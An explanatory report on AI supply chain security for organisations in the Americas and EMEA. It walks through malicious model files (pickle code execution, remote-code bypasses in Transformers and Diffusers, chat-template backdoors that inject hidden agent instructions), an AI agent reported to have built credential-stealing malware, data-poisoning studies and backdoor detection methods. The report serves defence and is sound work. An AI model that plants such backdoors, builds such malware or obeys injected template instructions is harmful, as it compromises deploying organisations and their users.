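# AI supply chain risks for organisations in the Americas and EMEA, and how to reduce them

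## What an AI supply chain is and how it creates exposure

An organisation's AI supply chain is everything from outside the organisation that its AI system depends on. Few organisations build an AI system entirely on their own. A company that puts an assistant on its website will usually rent a language model from one firm, run the website on another firm's servers, connect the two with free software maintained by volunteers, and take documents or data from other sources. Each of these outside parties is a supplier, even if it isn't paid. The deploying organisation is the company that puts the system to use and bears the consequences.

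The chain has six components:

- Data: the text, images and records from which a model learns, and the reference material that a finished model looks up while it works.
- Models: a model turns inputs into outputs using patterns from its training data. In practice it is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training has set.
- Software: the frameworks, libraries and tools that surround the model and make it usable.
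- Infrastructure: servers, storage and networks, often in a rented cloud.
- Hardware: the processors that do the calculation, with their drivers and firmware (the low-level software that operates a device).
- Third-party services: whatever an outside firm runs on the organisation's behalf, from data hosting up to the entire AI system.

This division comes from guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published in October 2025. Seven foreign agencies signed a revision in March 2026, which added advice on quarantining outside data and testing model performance, according to the summary of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Two signatories are in the Americas, the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (*Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*). The United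 Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre is the only one from Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). The others are from Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. No agency from Latin America, the European Union, the Middle East or Africa signed, and the guidance is advisory in every country.

The categories overlap because five of them describe what a thing is, while "third-party services" describes how an organisation gets it. A rented model, for example, is both a model and a service. Other groups divide the chain differently. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, divides it into data, model, application and infrastructure. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity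 Centre, uses five layers, from hardware up to the user's screen. The choice makes little difference, though a buyer probably does best with a list that names services explicitly, since services are most of what it buys.

Much of the chain is ordinary software with familiar security problems, and the eight agencies expect existing security practices to apply to it. Model weights are harder to inspect. A programmer reading source code may find the line that does the damage, but a model has no such line because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, its knowledge is spread across countless weighted connections. An attacker can alter a few weights, or slip chosen examples into the training data, and leave a model that behaves normally almost all the time.

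### Four ways of obtaining AI

How much of the supply chain an organisation can inspect depends mostly on how it gets its AI. It can send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's machines. It can buy a product with AI built in, such as an office suite or a claims system. It can also use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, usually from a model hub such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face alone held over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence think tank RUSI. Finally, an organisation can fine-tune an existing model in-house by training it further on its own examples.

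| Way of obtaining AI | What the organisation can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Its own requests, the answers, and whatever the supplier documents | What it sends, how it filters answers, and the model version while the supplier still offers a choice |
| AI inside a bought product | The product's output, often without knowing which model produced it | Settings and contract terms, and sometimes whether the feature is on |
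| Downloaded open-weight model | The weights and accompanying code, seldom the training data | The version, the machine it runs on, its network access |
| Model fine-tuned in-house | Its own training examples and test results, but no more of the original model than a downloader sees | All that a downloader can change, plus the model's behaviour |

The bought product is the least visible of the four. Its vendor may rent a hosted model from a second supplier, with which the customer has no contract. The product may also have had no AI when the customer bought it. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that vendors often add AI in routine updates. In a survey of 173 financial services professionals by the compliance company Ncontracts, reported in MBA NewsLink's *Ncontracts*, 72% said they were only partially aware of which of their vendors use AI.

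An organisation that downloads a model can keep an exact copy, test it for as long as it likes and run it without internet access, yet still have no idea what went into its training. If the organisation fine-tunes the model, it sees clearly only that last stage of training. Fine-tuning can disrupt some hidden faults in the original model, but it does not prove that a particular fault has gone. It also creates a new exposure, because bad examples can enter the training data after the model has passed its safety checks.

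### How much organisations actually see

In a survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of respondents said that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so 78% is about 14 people, and one different answer would have moved the figure by more than five points. The respondents completed the survey ahead of a workshop on AI supply chains, and came from organisations such as Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and the British government. They know the subject, but their answers are not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is.

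Larger surveys from 2026 cover somewhat different questions. The SANS Institute, a US cybersecurity training company, collected 536 responses from security and IT practitioners around the world. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 63% cited a lack of visibility into where their organisations use AI models and what those models expose, up from 56% a year earlier. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, many of which sell security products. The 63% figure concerns AI inside the respondents' own organisations, and a firm could have a complete list of its AI tools yet know nothing about the suppliers and components behind them. The World Economic Forum came closer to measuring supply chain visibility, finding that 33% of organisations comprehensively map their supply chains, but its question covered digital suppliers of every sort.

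In a survey of more than 650 senior security leaders in North America and Europe, 90% said that they had visibility into their AI footprint, yet 59% confirmed or suspected "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval, according to Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026). If everyone answered both questions, at least 49% gave both answers. "Visibility" in such surveys may mean little more than a list of approved tools. Bromiley found a similar mismatch over suppliers. In that survey, 69% of organisations assess the AI risk of third parties, and 47% trust vendors to manage that risk without an audit. These larger surveys agree with the Oxford and Plexal result in direction, but they do not establish the size of the gap.

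### How components arrive, and what a check can prove

Most AI software reaches an organisation through a package registry, a public store of software libraries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A developer names one library, and a tool fetches it and every other library it relies on. This often happens inside a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software. Build pipelines are valuable to attackers because they pull in outside code with little human attention and usually hold the passwords and keys for publishing the finished product.

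An organisation can do two basic checks on a downloaded file, using a hash and a signature. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file's contents, and changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint. If the download's hash matches the one the supplier published, the organisation has the file the supplier meant to publish, unless someone has replaced the published hash as well. A signature guards against that substitution because it is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved the file, so an attacker would have to obtain the key too.

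The full text of the eight-country guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, notes that both checks compare a file with its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. If somebody poisoned a dataset before its supplier released it, the hash will still match. If an attacker controls the supplier's build pipeline, the attacker's version will carry a genuine signature. Provenance records and bills of materials are meant to reveal more of this earlier history by documenting where a component came from and what is in it.

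### Three kinds of exposure

A supply chain can hurt a deploying organisation in three ways: a component does harm, a supplier loses what it holds, or supply stops.

A harmful component does its damage inside the organisation's own systems. It might be a library that contains malware, a model file that runs hidden code when opened, or a dataset altered so that a model trained on it makes a mistake the attacker chose. The harm is usually deliberate, but the eight agencies also count low-quality and biased data as a supply chain risk. The organisation can at least test or isolate the component before relying on it.

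A breach at a supplier can expose a customer's data even if the customer's own defences are excellent. AI suppliers are attractive targets because they collect and keep so much, including questions, uploaded documents, logs, and the keys that connect them to their customers' systems. Scanning files does not protect against this kind of breach. The damage depends on how much the supplier held and how quickly the customer can cancel any stolen keys.

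Supply can stop without an attack. A supplier may go bankrupt, withdraw a model or make a mistake. In October 2025, a configuration error at Amazon's cloud division affected thousands of organisations. Organisations can prepare by setting up another way to do the work and testing it beforehand.

Sorting risks by how the harm arrives is a better guide to which control to buy than sorting them by what the victim loses. Security specialists more often sort by loss of confidentiality, integrity (the data and the system are as they should be) or availability. That scheme is sound, but one piece of malware in a library can destroy all three. Sorting by how the harm arrives also shows a trade-off between ways of obtaining AI. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own machines sends no questions to the model's maker, and the maker cannot switch the copy off, but the organisation has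 put an outsider's file on those machines. With a hosted model, it avoids running that file but sends its questions to a provider that can cut off access.

### Inherited access

The damage a harmful component can do depends largely on where it runs, because it can usually reach whatever its surroundings can reach (inherited access). An operating system grants permissions to the account a program runs under, and a library inside that program normally runs with the same permissions. Suppose a claims program can read the customer database, and a developer adds a small library to tidy up the dates. The library can now read the database too, and it can probably also read any keys the program keeps in memory and send them out over the program's internet connection.

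Weights are a partial exception. In a file format that stores only numbers they cannot open a file or contact a server, and all they can affect is the model's output. How far that output reaches depends on what acts on it. If a person reads it, not very far. An agent, though, is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or reading email, and Bromiley observes that agents inherit the permissions of the users and service accounts behind them. (A service account belongs to a program instead of a person.)

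The World Economic Forum uses "inheritance risk" to mean the inability to assure the integrity of third-party software, hardware and services, which its respondents ranked as the top supply chain risk. This differs from inherited access, which concerns how far problems spread if a component is unsound.

The standard answer to inherited access is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires. A document search program, for example, needs to read documents but not to delete them, look at the payroll or contact arbitrary internet addresses. Least privilege limits the damage even when nobody has noticed that a component is malicious, whereas a scanner helps only if it detects the problem. But least privilege cannot remove access that the task requires, so an assistant that must read medical reports could still leak them.

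### Compromise and ordinary misuse

In a supply chain compromise, someone has subverted a component or its supplier. Many other problems with AI involve no tampering. In ordinary misuse, for example, the model is what the supplier meant to deliver but a person uses it badly, as when a customer coaxes a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer or a clerk pastes a confidential file into the wrong window. A reasonable test is whether the harm would have happened with an untouched copy of every component. If it would have, replacing the model with an identical one won't help. After a compromise, the organisation has to find every copy of the bad component.

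Some cases are hard to classify as either supply chain risk or misuse. In indirect prompt injection, a model treats part of the data it reads as an instruction. The eight agencies count this as one use of poisoned data, which is clearly right if the text came in a purchased dataset. If a claimant typed the same words into a claim form, it is misuse, because no supplier was involved. Shadow AI involves both. An employee who signs up for an unapproved chatbot is misusing a sound product, but has also added a supplier that nobody assessed and that can lose the data like any other.

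### An example: an insurer in seven cities

A hypothetical insurer has offices in New York, Toronto, São Paulo, Frankfurt, London, Riyadh and Johannesburg. Its claims assistant uses a hosted model behind an AI gateway, software that routes requests to several model suppliers and stores the keys for them. The assistant also uses a downloaded open-weight model to search documents, a bought dataset and two agent tools. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, reported that real insurers also rely heavily on outside providers, and either buy finished products or build on pre-trained models. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers in EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. In the hypothetical insurer's assistant, the search model, the dataset and the tools are the components most likely to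 do harm from inside. The hosted model's supplier receives claimants' details, and the gateway holds keys that a thief could use. If the hosted model becomes unavailable, the assistant stops in all seven cities unless the gateway can send the work to a tested alternative.

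## Malicious code in model files

An open-weight model usually comes with other files, because model hubs deliver it as a repository, a folder that may also hold a configuration file, Python programs and a prompt template. Malicious code in a model file means that one of these extra files, or the file that stores the weights, contains harmful code that the organisation's computers will run or harmful instructions that the model will follow.

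Malicious code in model files is a different problem from a model whose learned behaviour someone has altered, for example by planting a backdoor in the weights. If the harm would disappear when only the weights were kept, it came from the packaging, meaning everything else supplied with the model. Packaging is also much easier to check than weights, since a person can read a program or a template.

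### Saved objects that run code on loading

To share a model, a developer has to save it from the computer's memory to a file, a process called serialisation. Loading the file reverses the process. Python, the main language of AI work, has a built-in tool for this called pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out as it reads the file. These instructions can call other functions on the machine, so whoever writes the file can add their own code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which the added code deletes all of a developer's files as soon as they load the model, before they have used it.

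Other formats describe the model as data or store only the weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the options in five popular AI frameworks, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras. The table covers several of those options, plus safetensors and GGUF, two common formats for sharing weights.

| Format | What the file holds | What can happen on loading |
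|---|---|---|
| Pickle, loaded without restrictions | The whole model | Any code in the file runs |
| Pickle, loaded by PyTorch in weights-only mode | Weights | PyTorch accepts only arrays of numbers and simple data types |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The model's calculations and weights | Harmful code can run, by design |
| Keras archive, loaded in safe mode | A description of the model, and its weights | Keras blocks embedded code, unless the block has a flaw |
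| Safetensors | Weights | Nothing in the file runs |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | The template runs later, at every prompt |

The unsafe formats remain in use because they are convenient. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that a safetensors file cannot store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run. Older systems may also accept only the older formats.

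### Code that a repository asks the user to trust

Some models have a design that the standard software doesn't yet support, so their publishers include Python files that define it and name those files in the model's configuration file. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, is supposed to run these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. A user who does so lets the publisher run any program with that user's access.

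In 2026 researchers found several ways to bypass the protection that leaving the option off should provide. In one, a single field in the configuration file made Transformers fetch and run code from a repository of the attacker's choice. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports that the flaw was exposed for about six months, from version 4.56.0 until the release of version 5.3.0 in March 2026, and affected only machines that also had an optional package called `kernels`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. An organisation that doesn't know whether it had `kernels` installed should use this wider range. A second flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), let the configuration of one type of model override the user's choice to leave the option off.

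Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had a similar weakness. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. When the user named no custom program, a quirk made the loader look for a file called `None.py`, which the check ignored, so an attacker only had to supply a file with that name. Another flaw arose because Diffusers fetched the configuration and the rest of the model in two requests about 0.3 seconds apart. A publisher who changed the configuration between the requests could get code past the check. Hugging Face fixed these flaws on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the moment of loading.

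In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing servers through a remote-code loader and a template, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

An attacker may not need to exploit a flaw if users will run a script by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and included a loading script that fetched password-stealing malware on Windows machines. The repository was among the top trending on Hugging Face and showed over 200,000 downloads before the company removed it.

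### Templates that shape every prompt

A language model takes in a single stream of text and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into that stream, marking which parts come from the user and which from the operator. It runs every time someone sends a message. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

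Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the chat template. They added fewer than ten lines that checked the user's message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase appeared, the template put hidden instructions at the top of the prompt, above the operator's own. Otherwise it behaved exactly like the original. Across 18 models and four programs for running them, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change when the trigger was absent. Hugging Face's automated scans missed the altered files.

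Filters that screen users' messages don't catch the hidden instructions, because the instructions never pass through them. Most software confines the template to a restricted engine, so it usually cannot run programs on the machine. The harm comes when a person or program acts on the model's output.

### The Malspark scan

The attack has since appeared outside the laboratory. On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title overstates the result, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and loading any of the five models did no harm by itself.

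Three of the models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the models' template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to run commands.

The other two models, from an account called Mir2k, had 1,946 of the downloads. Each carried a Windows remote access trojan (malware that lets an outsider control the machine) attached after the weights, where the software that runs GGUF files never reads. At first nothing in the file would start it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) dates the account's repositories to 22 November and the change of template to 26 November. After that change, the model began every answer with a line of code that would unpack and start the trojan if the user pasted it into Windows' command tool.

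A clean scan applies only to the version of the file that was scanned, so each new version needs its own scan. An organisation that scanned one of the Mir2k templates on 25 November would have correctly found nothing wrong, but a program that fetched the model under the same name two days later would have received a different file.

The 25 November file already carried the trojan. Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert, according to ThreatRoundup, so an organisation also needs to rescan its stored models when its tools improve. Removing a model from the hub does not recall the copies. The count had reached 2,807 before Hugging Face finished taking the models down on 29 November, according to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported a copy still live on Ollama, another download site.

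### An attack built by an AI agent

The software security company JFrog found an attempt to use all three routes at once. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake version of a Llama model on 24 November. The fake contained custom code, two malicious pickle files and a template written to break out of its restricted engine. An AI agent had built it, and the agent's test run exposed the agent's keys 14 seconds after the upload.

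Five hours later the same account published a second "model" that contained only code and no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. The hub showed no warning. Both versions collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to a repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its servers contact Hugging Face, as most users of open-weight models must, could easily mistake that traffic for normal use. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim.

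### Why the counts differ so much

Malspark found five bad models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took a larger set and studied whether developers use models despite security warnings. They started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI, whose scanner is integrated with Hugging Face, had flagged by January 2026. They then searched for the models' names on GitHub, where developers publish source code, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories.

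The two totals measure different things. Protect AI flags files that could run code when loaded or used, whatever the publisher intended. For example, the flagged model that appears most often on GitHub is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Malspark reported only models with hostile instructions in their templates, some of which also had a hidden program. It would not have counted a malicious pickle file, so its five models are not simply the worst of the 16,977. The Malspark scan also could not have found JFrog's fake Llama model, which was gone two days before the scan.

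The total depends on the definition used. JFrog also found 201 model repositories that criminals had set up as part of a campaign to lure gamers to malware on another site, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Some were empty, so they would count as malicious repositories but not as malicious models. Intent can be hard to establish even when researchers have the file. HITB carried a report of an earlier model that gave a remote device full control of the user's machine. When JFrog's researchers ran the model in a laboratory, it connected to the remote device but did nothing more, which raised the possibility that another researcher had made it.

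Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers load the flagged models. They excluded test files, traced each model's name through the code, and identified 554 places where the way the code loaded a model could matter for that model's particular fault. They judged the loading unsafe in 553 of these. They also found 48 places where the developer had explicitly allowed remote code. None of the recurring patterns included a hash check or any other verification of the file.

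The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger. In 277 of those places, the developer had left out or switched off an available safety setting. Leaving it out is sometimes harmless on an up-to-date machine, because PyTorch has used its weights-only mode by default since version 2.6 and Keras turns on safe mode by default. But in most of the other places, the function the developer called had no such safeguard. A model's name in source code also doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model. The finding that nobody verifies files is more worrying than the 553, because it doesn't depend on how accurate Protect AI's labels are.

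### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Malicious models are so rare that even a very good scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Imagine one that catches all five of Malspark's models and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

- Real alarms: 5
- False alarms: 0.1% of 3,273,384, or about 3,270
- Chance that a given alarm is real: 5 in about 3,280, or roughly 1 in 656

For half of its alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 1.5 models per million. The assumed error rate of 0.1% isn't especially pessimistic. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025 and raised 16,977 flags by January 2026, so it flagged at most about 1.2% of what it scanned. If a tenth of those flags were mistakes, the error rate would be around 0.1%.

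Each alarm would be more likely to be real if the scanner checked only GGUF repositories. All five models were GGUF files, and Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories. The same scanner would raise about 226 false alarms there, and 1 alarm in 46 would be real.

These numbers are a bigger problem for the hub than for its customers. At that error rate, a company that downloads 40 models a year would expect about one false alarm every 25 years, so it can investigate every warning. But it shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. The calculation assumes a scanner that misses nothing, but the hub's scanners missed both the templates that Fogel and colleagues altered and JFrog's model without weights.

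### Controls and their gaps

Safetensors is the simplest improvement, because it prevents attacks through pickle files. The loader also rejects a file with extra data after the weights, so the Mir2k trojan could not have been hidden there. But the format protects only that one file, and an attack can still come through the repository's custom code, configuration file or chat template. Old files also remain in use. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of 24 models fine-tuned from one flagged model had moved to safetensors.

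If a model comes only as a pickle or a Keras archive, safe-loading settings reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Digregorio and colleagues looked for flaws in settings that frameworks promote as secure and found six, some in Keras's safe mode. Each let an attacker run any code. They also surveyed users and found that words like "safe" in the documentation made them trust the software more than they should.

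Organisations should refuse remote code by default and allow exceptions only after someone has read the Python files. The flaws in Transformers and Diffusers show that this setting protects users only if the library enforces it correctly, so prompt updates matter as much as the setting. Some models won't load under this policy because they need their custom code.

Hubs keep every saved state of a repository as a numbered revision, and a program can request one exact revision instead of the newest. Systems fixed to an earlier revision would not have loaded the changed Mir2k templates. Fixing the revision should also prevent the timing attack on Diffusers, because the configuration can no longer change between the two requests. However, it does not remove anything malicious already in that revision, such as a dormant trojan, and it does not cover code that the configuration fetches from a second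 repository, as in the first Transformers flaw.

For chat templates, the organisation can supply its own reviewed copy and ignore the one in the file. Reading hundreds of lines to find ten bad ones is unreliable, and it is easier to compare the template with the original model maker's version. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so most templates are copies. Any difference from the maker's version deserves an explanation. The comparison does not help if the maker's own version is malicious.

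An internal store of approved models combines these checks. Someone reviews a model once and saves the exact revision on the organisation's own server, and everyone else downloads it from there. If a model later turns out to be malicious, the organisation can use the store's records to find who downloaded it. However, a malicious model approved by mistake becomes available to everyone, and staff in a hurry may go straight to the public hub unless the network blocks it. Local copies can also create a false sense of safety. Because of one of the Diffusers flaws, the library skipped its check for custom code when loading a model from a local copy, which is how many internal stores would deliver it.

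Loading a model in isolation limits the damage if all the other checks fail. The first load should take place on a machine with no passwords, customer data or internet connection. The malware that JFrog found would have had little to steal there and no way to send it out. In service, the model needs some access again, but least privilege still applies. The hypothetical insurer's search model, for example, does not need write access to Hugging Face. A short trial in isolation may miss a template that activates only on a trigger phrase. Isolation would not have stopped the Mir2k attack, because the harmful line leaves the isolated machine as ordinary text and a person runs it somewhere else.

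## Poisoned data and tampered models

Data poisoning means altering data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as an attacker wants. In direct tampering, the attacker changes a finished model's weights and passes on the altered copy. Either method can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a phrase or a file name. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears. Malware scanners can't detect this instruction because it is stored in the weights and doesn't run as code.

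Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, tampered with an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. She fine-tuned it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

Poor data differs from poisoned data because its errors are accidental. Mislabelled claims or outdated addresses tend to cause mistakes on many ordinary inputs, where testing can find them. Drift occurs when the world changes after a model is trained. A fraud model trained before a new scam appeared will miss the scam, even though the model's hash hasn't changed since installation. Retraining on newer data usually fixes drift, but it won't remove poison if the poisoned records are still in the dataset.

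### Before training and at run time

Attackers can also poison the data a model reads while it is running, for example by hiding instructions in an email or website. This is called indirect prompt injection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking.

Deleting a poisoned document from a search index ends the attack, although it can't undo what an agent has already done. If a model has already learned from the document in its training data, the organisation has to retrain it from clean data or replace it, because deleting the document doesn't change the model.

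### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The team trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the larger ones were generally trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, a harmless effect that is easy to measure.

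The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents on models of every size tested, but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet attacking it took no more poisoned documents.

Poisoning a large model takes much less work if the attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoning 0.1% of them would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the team used, but 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the tokens, were enough. Doubling the training data would double the attacker's work under the old assumption, but with a fixed count it only gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

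The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which more deploying organisations do themselves. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to implant this behaviour, so an organisation can't rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data.

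The experiment did not show that 250 documents can plant subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code for a particular customer. It also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as the team continued training the model on clean text. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

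### Follow-up work in 2026

Two 2026 studies examined these open questions, though neither exactly repeats the original experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

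The backdoor survived. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, and the smallest on 13.1%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

However, this harmful behaviour took far more than 250 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents were about 200 tokens each, so together they held about as much text as the 250 in the earlier experiment. At that length, the 0.1% dose is about 500,000 documents. The team didn't test the more effective file-path trigger at low doses, so the minimum for a dangerous backdoor is still unknown.

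Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how poison could reach the training data in the first place. They simulated adding comments to stored copies of web pages and passed the pages through a standard cleaning process:

- Pages with a comment section: 3.4%
- Added comments that survived text extraction: 71.9%
- Pages with a surviving comment that passed the quality filters: 5.5%
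- Overall chance that an attempt reaches the training data: 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection, which is feasible with automated posting.

The same team then trained models, without a trigger, on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the 0.1% dose, the text moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model 19 percentage points towards the favoured company, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with size.

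One possible reason is that ordinary training conversations contain plenty of material that could overwrite a general preference but almost none that involves a secret trigger. The format of the poisoned data may matter too. Graf and colleagues wrote theirs as questions and answers. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations instead of prose, the file-path trigger's success rate on the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. But even that weaker attack grew with model size, so the disagreement isn't fully explained. Until it is, a buyer shouldn't assume that a supplier's later training has removed the effects of poisoned data.

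### Why acceptance tests miss a rare trigger

A backdoored model usually passes an acceptance test, because the test checks whether the model performs well enough on typical inputs. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one request per million, and an organisation tests the model with 10,000 requests:

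- Chance that the trigger appears in the test: 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%
- Requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it: about 3 million

The attacker can type the trigger into a claim form rather than wait for it to appear by chance. Guessing the trigger is impractical if it has to be exact, because even one small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 119 trillion three-token triggers.

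Testers have somewhat better odds than this suggests, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in one small model about half the time. Realistic test data also helps against triggers that occur naturally. A test that uses the organisation's own file paths, name and customer records could activate a backdoor aimed at that organisation, while a public benchmark almost certainly won't.

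### Detecting backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records the text it generates under 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and checks whether adding one of them to a prompt disturbs the model's internal activity and changes its answers.

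An organisation that has a suspect model's full weights and a trusted copy of the model it was fine-tuned from can look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token and compares the results with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most is often part of the trigger.

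*LoRAScan* (2026) checks for backdoor prompts while a model is in use, but it covers only adapters, small sets of extra weights that many organisations use to fine-tune models cheaply. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether an organisation that can reach a model only through prompts could expose a trigger by feeding the model's answers back to it.

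| Method | Access it needs | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a machine to run the model | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that caused insecure code; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Triggers that depend on meaning or context |
| Khilar | Weights, the trusted original and about five clean fine-tuned models | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models | Attackers who train the model to evade the method |
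| *LoRAScan* | The adapter's internal activity during use | Rejected 98.49% of backdoor prompts and passed 96.59% of clean ones | Backdoors outside the adapter |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Prompts only | A trigger surfaced in about 2% of rounds | Found nothing in the Gemma-3 model |

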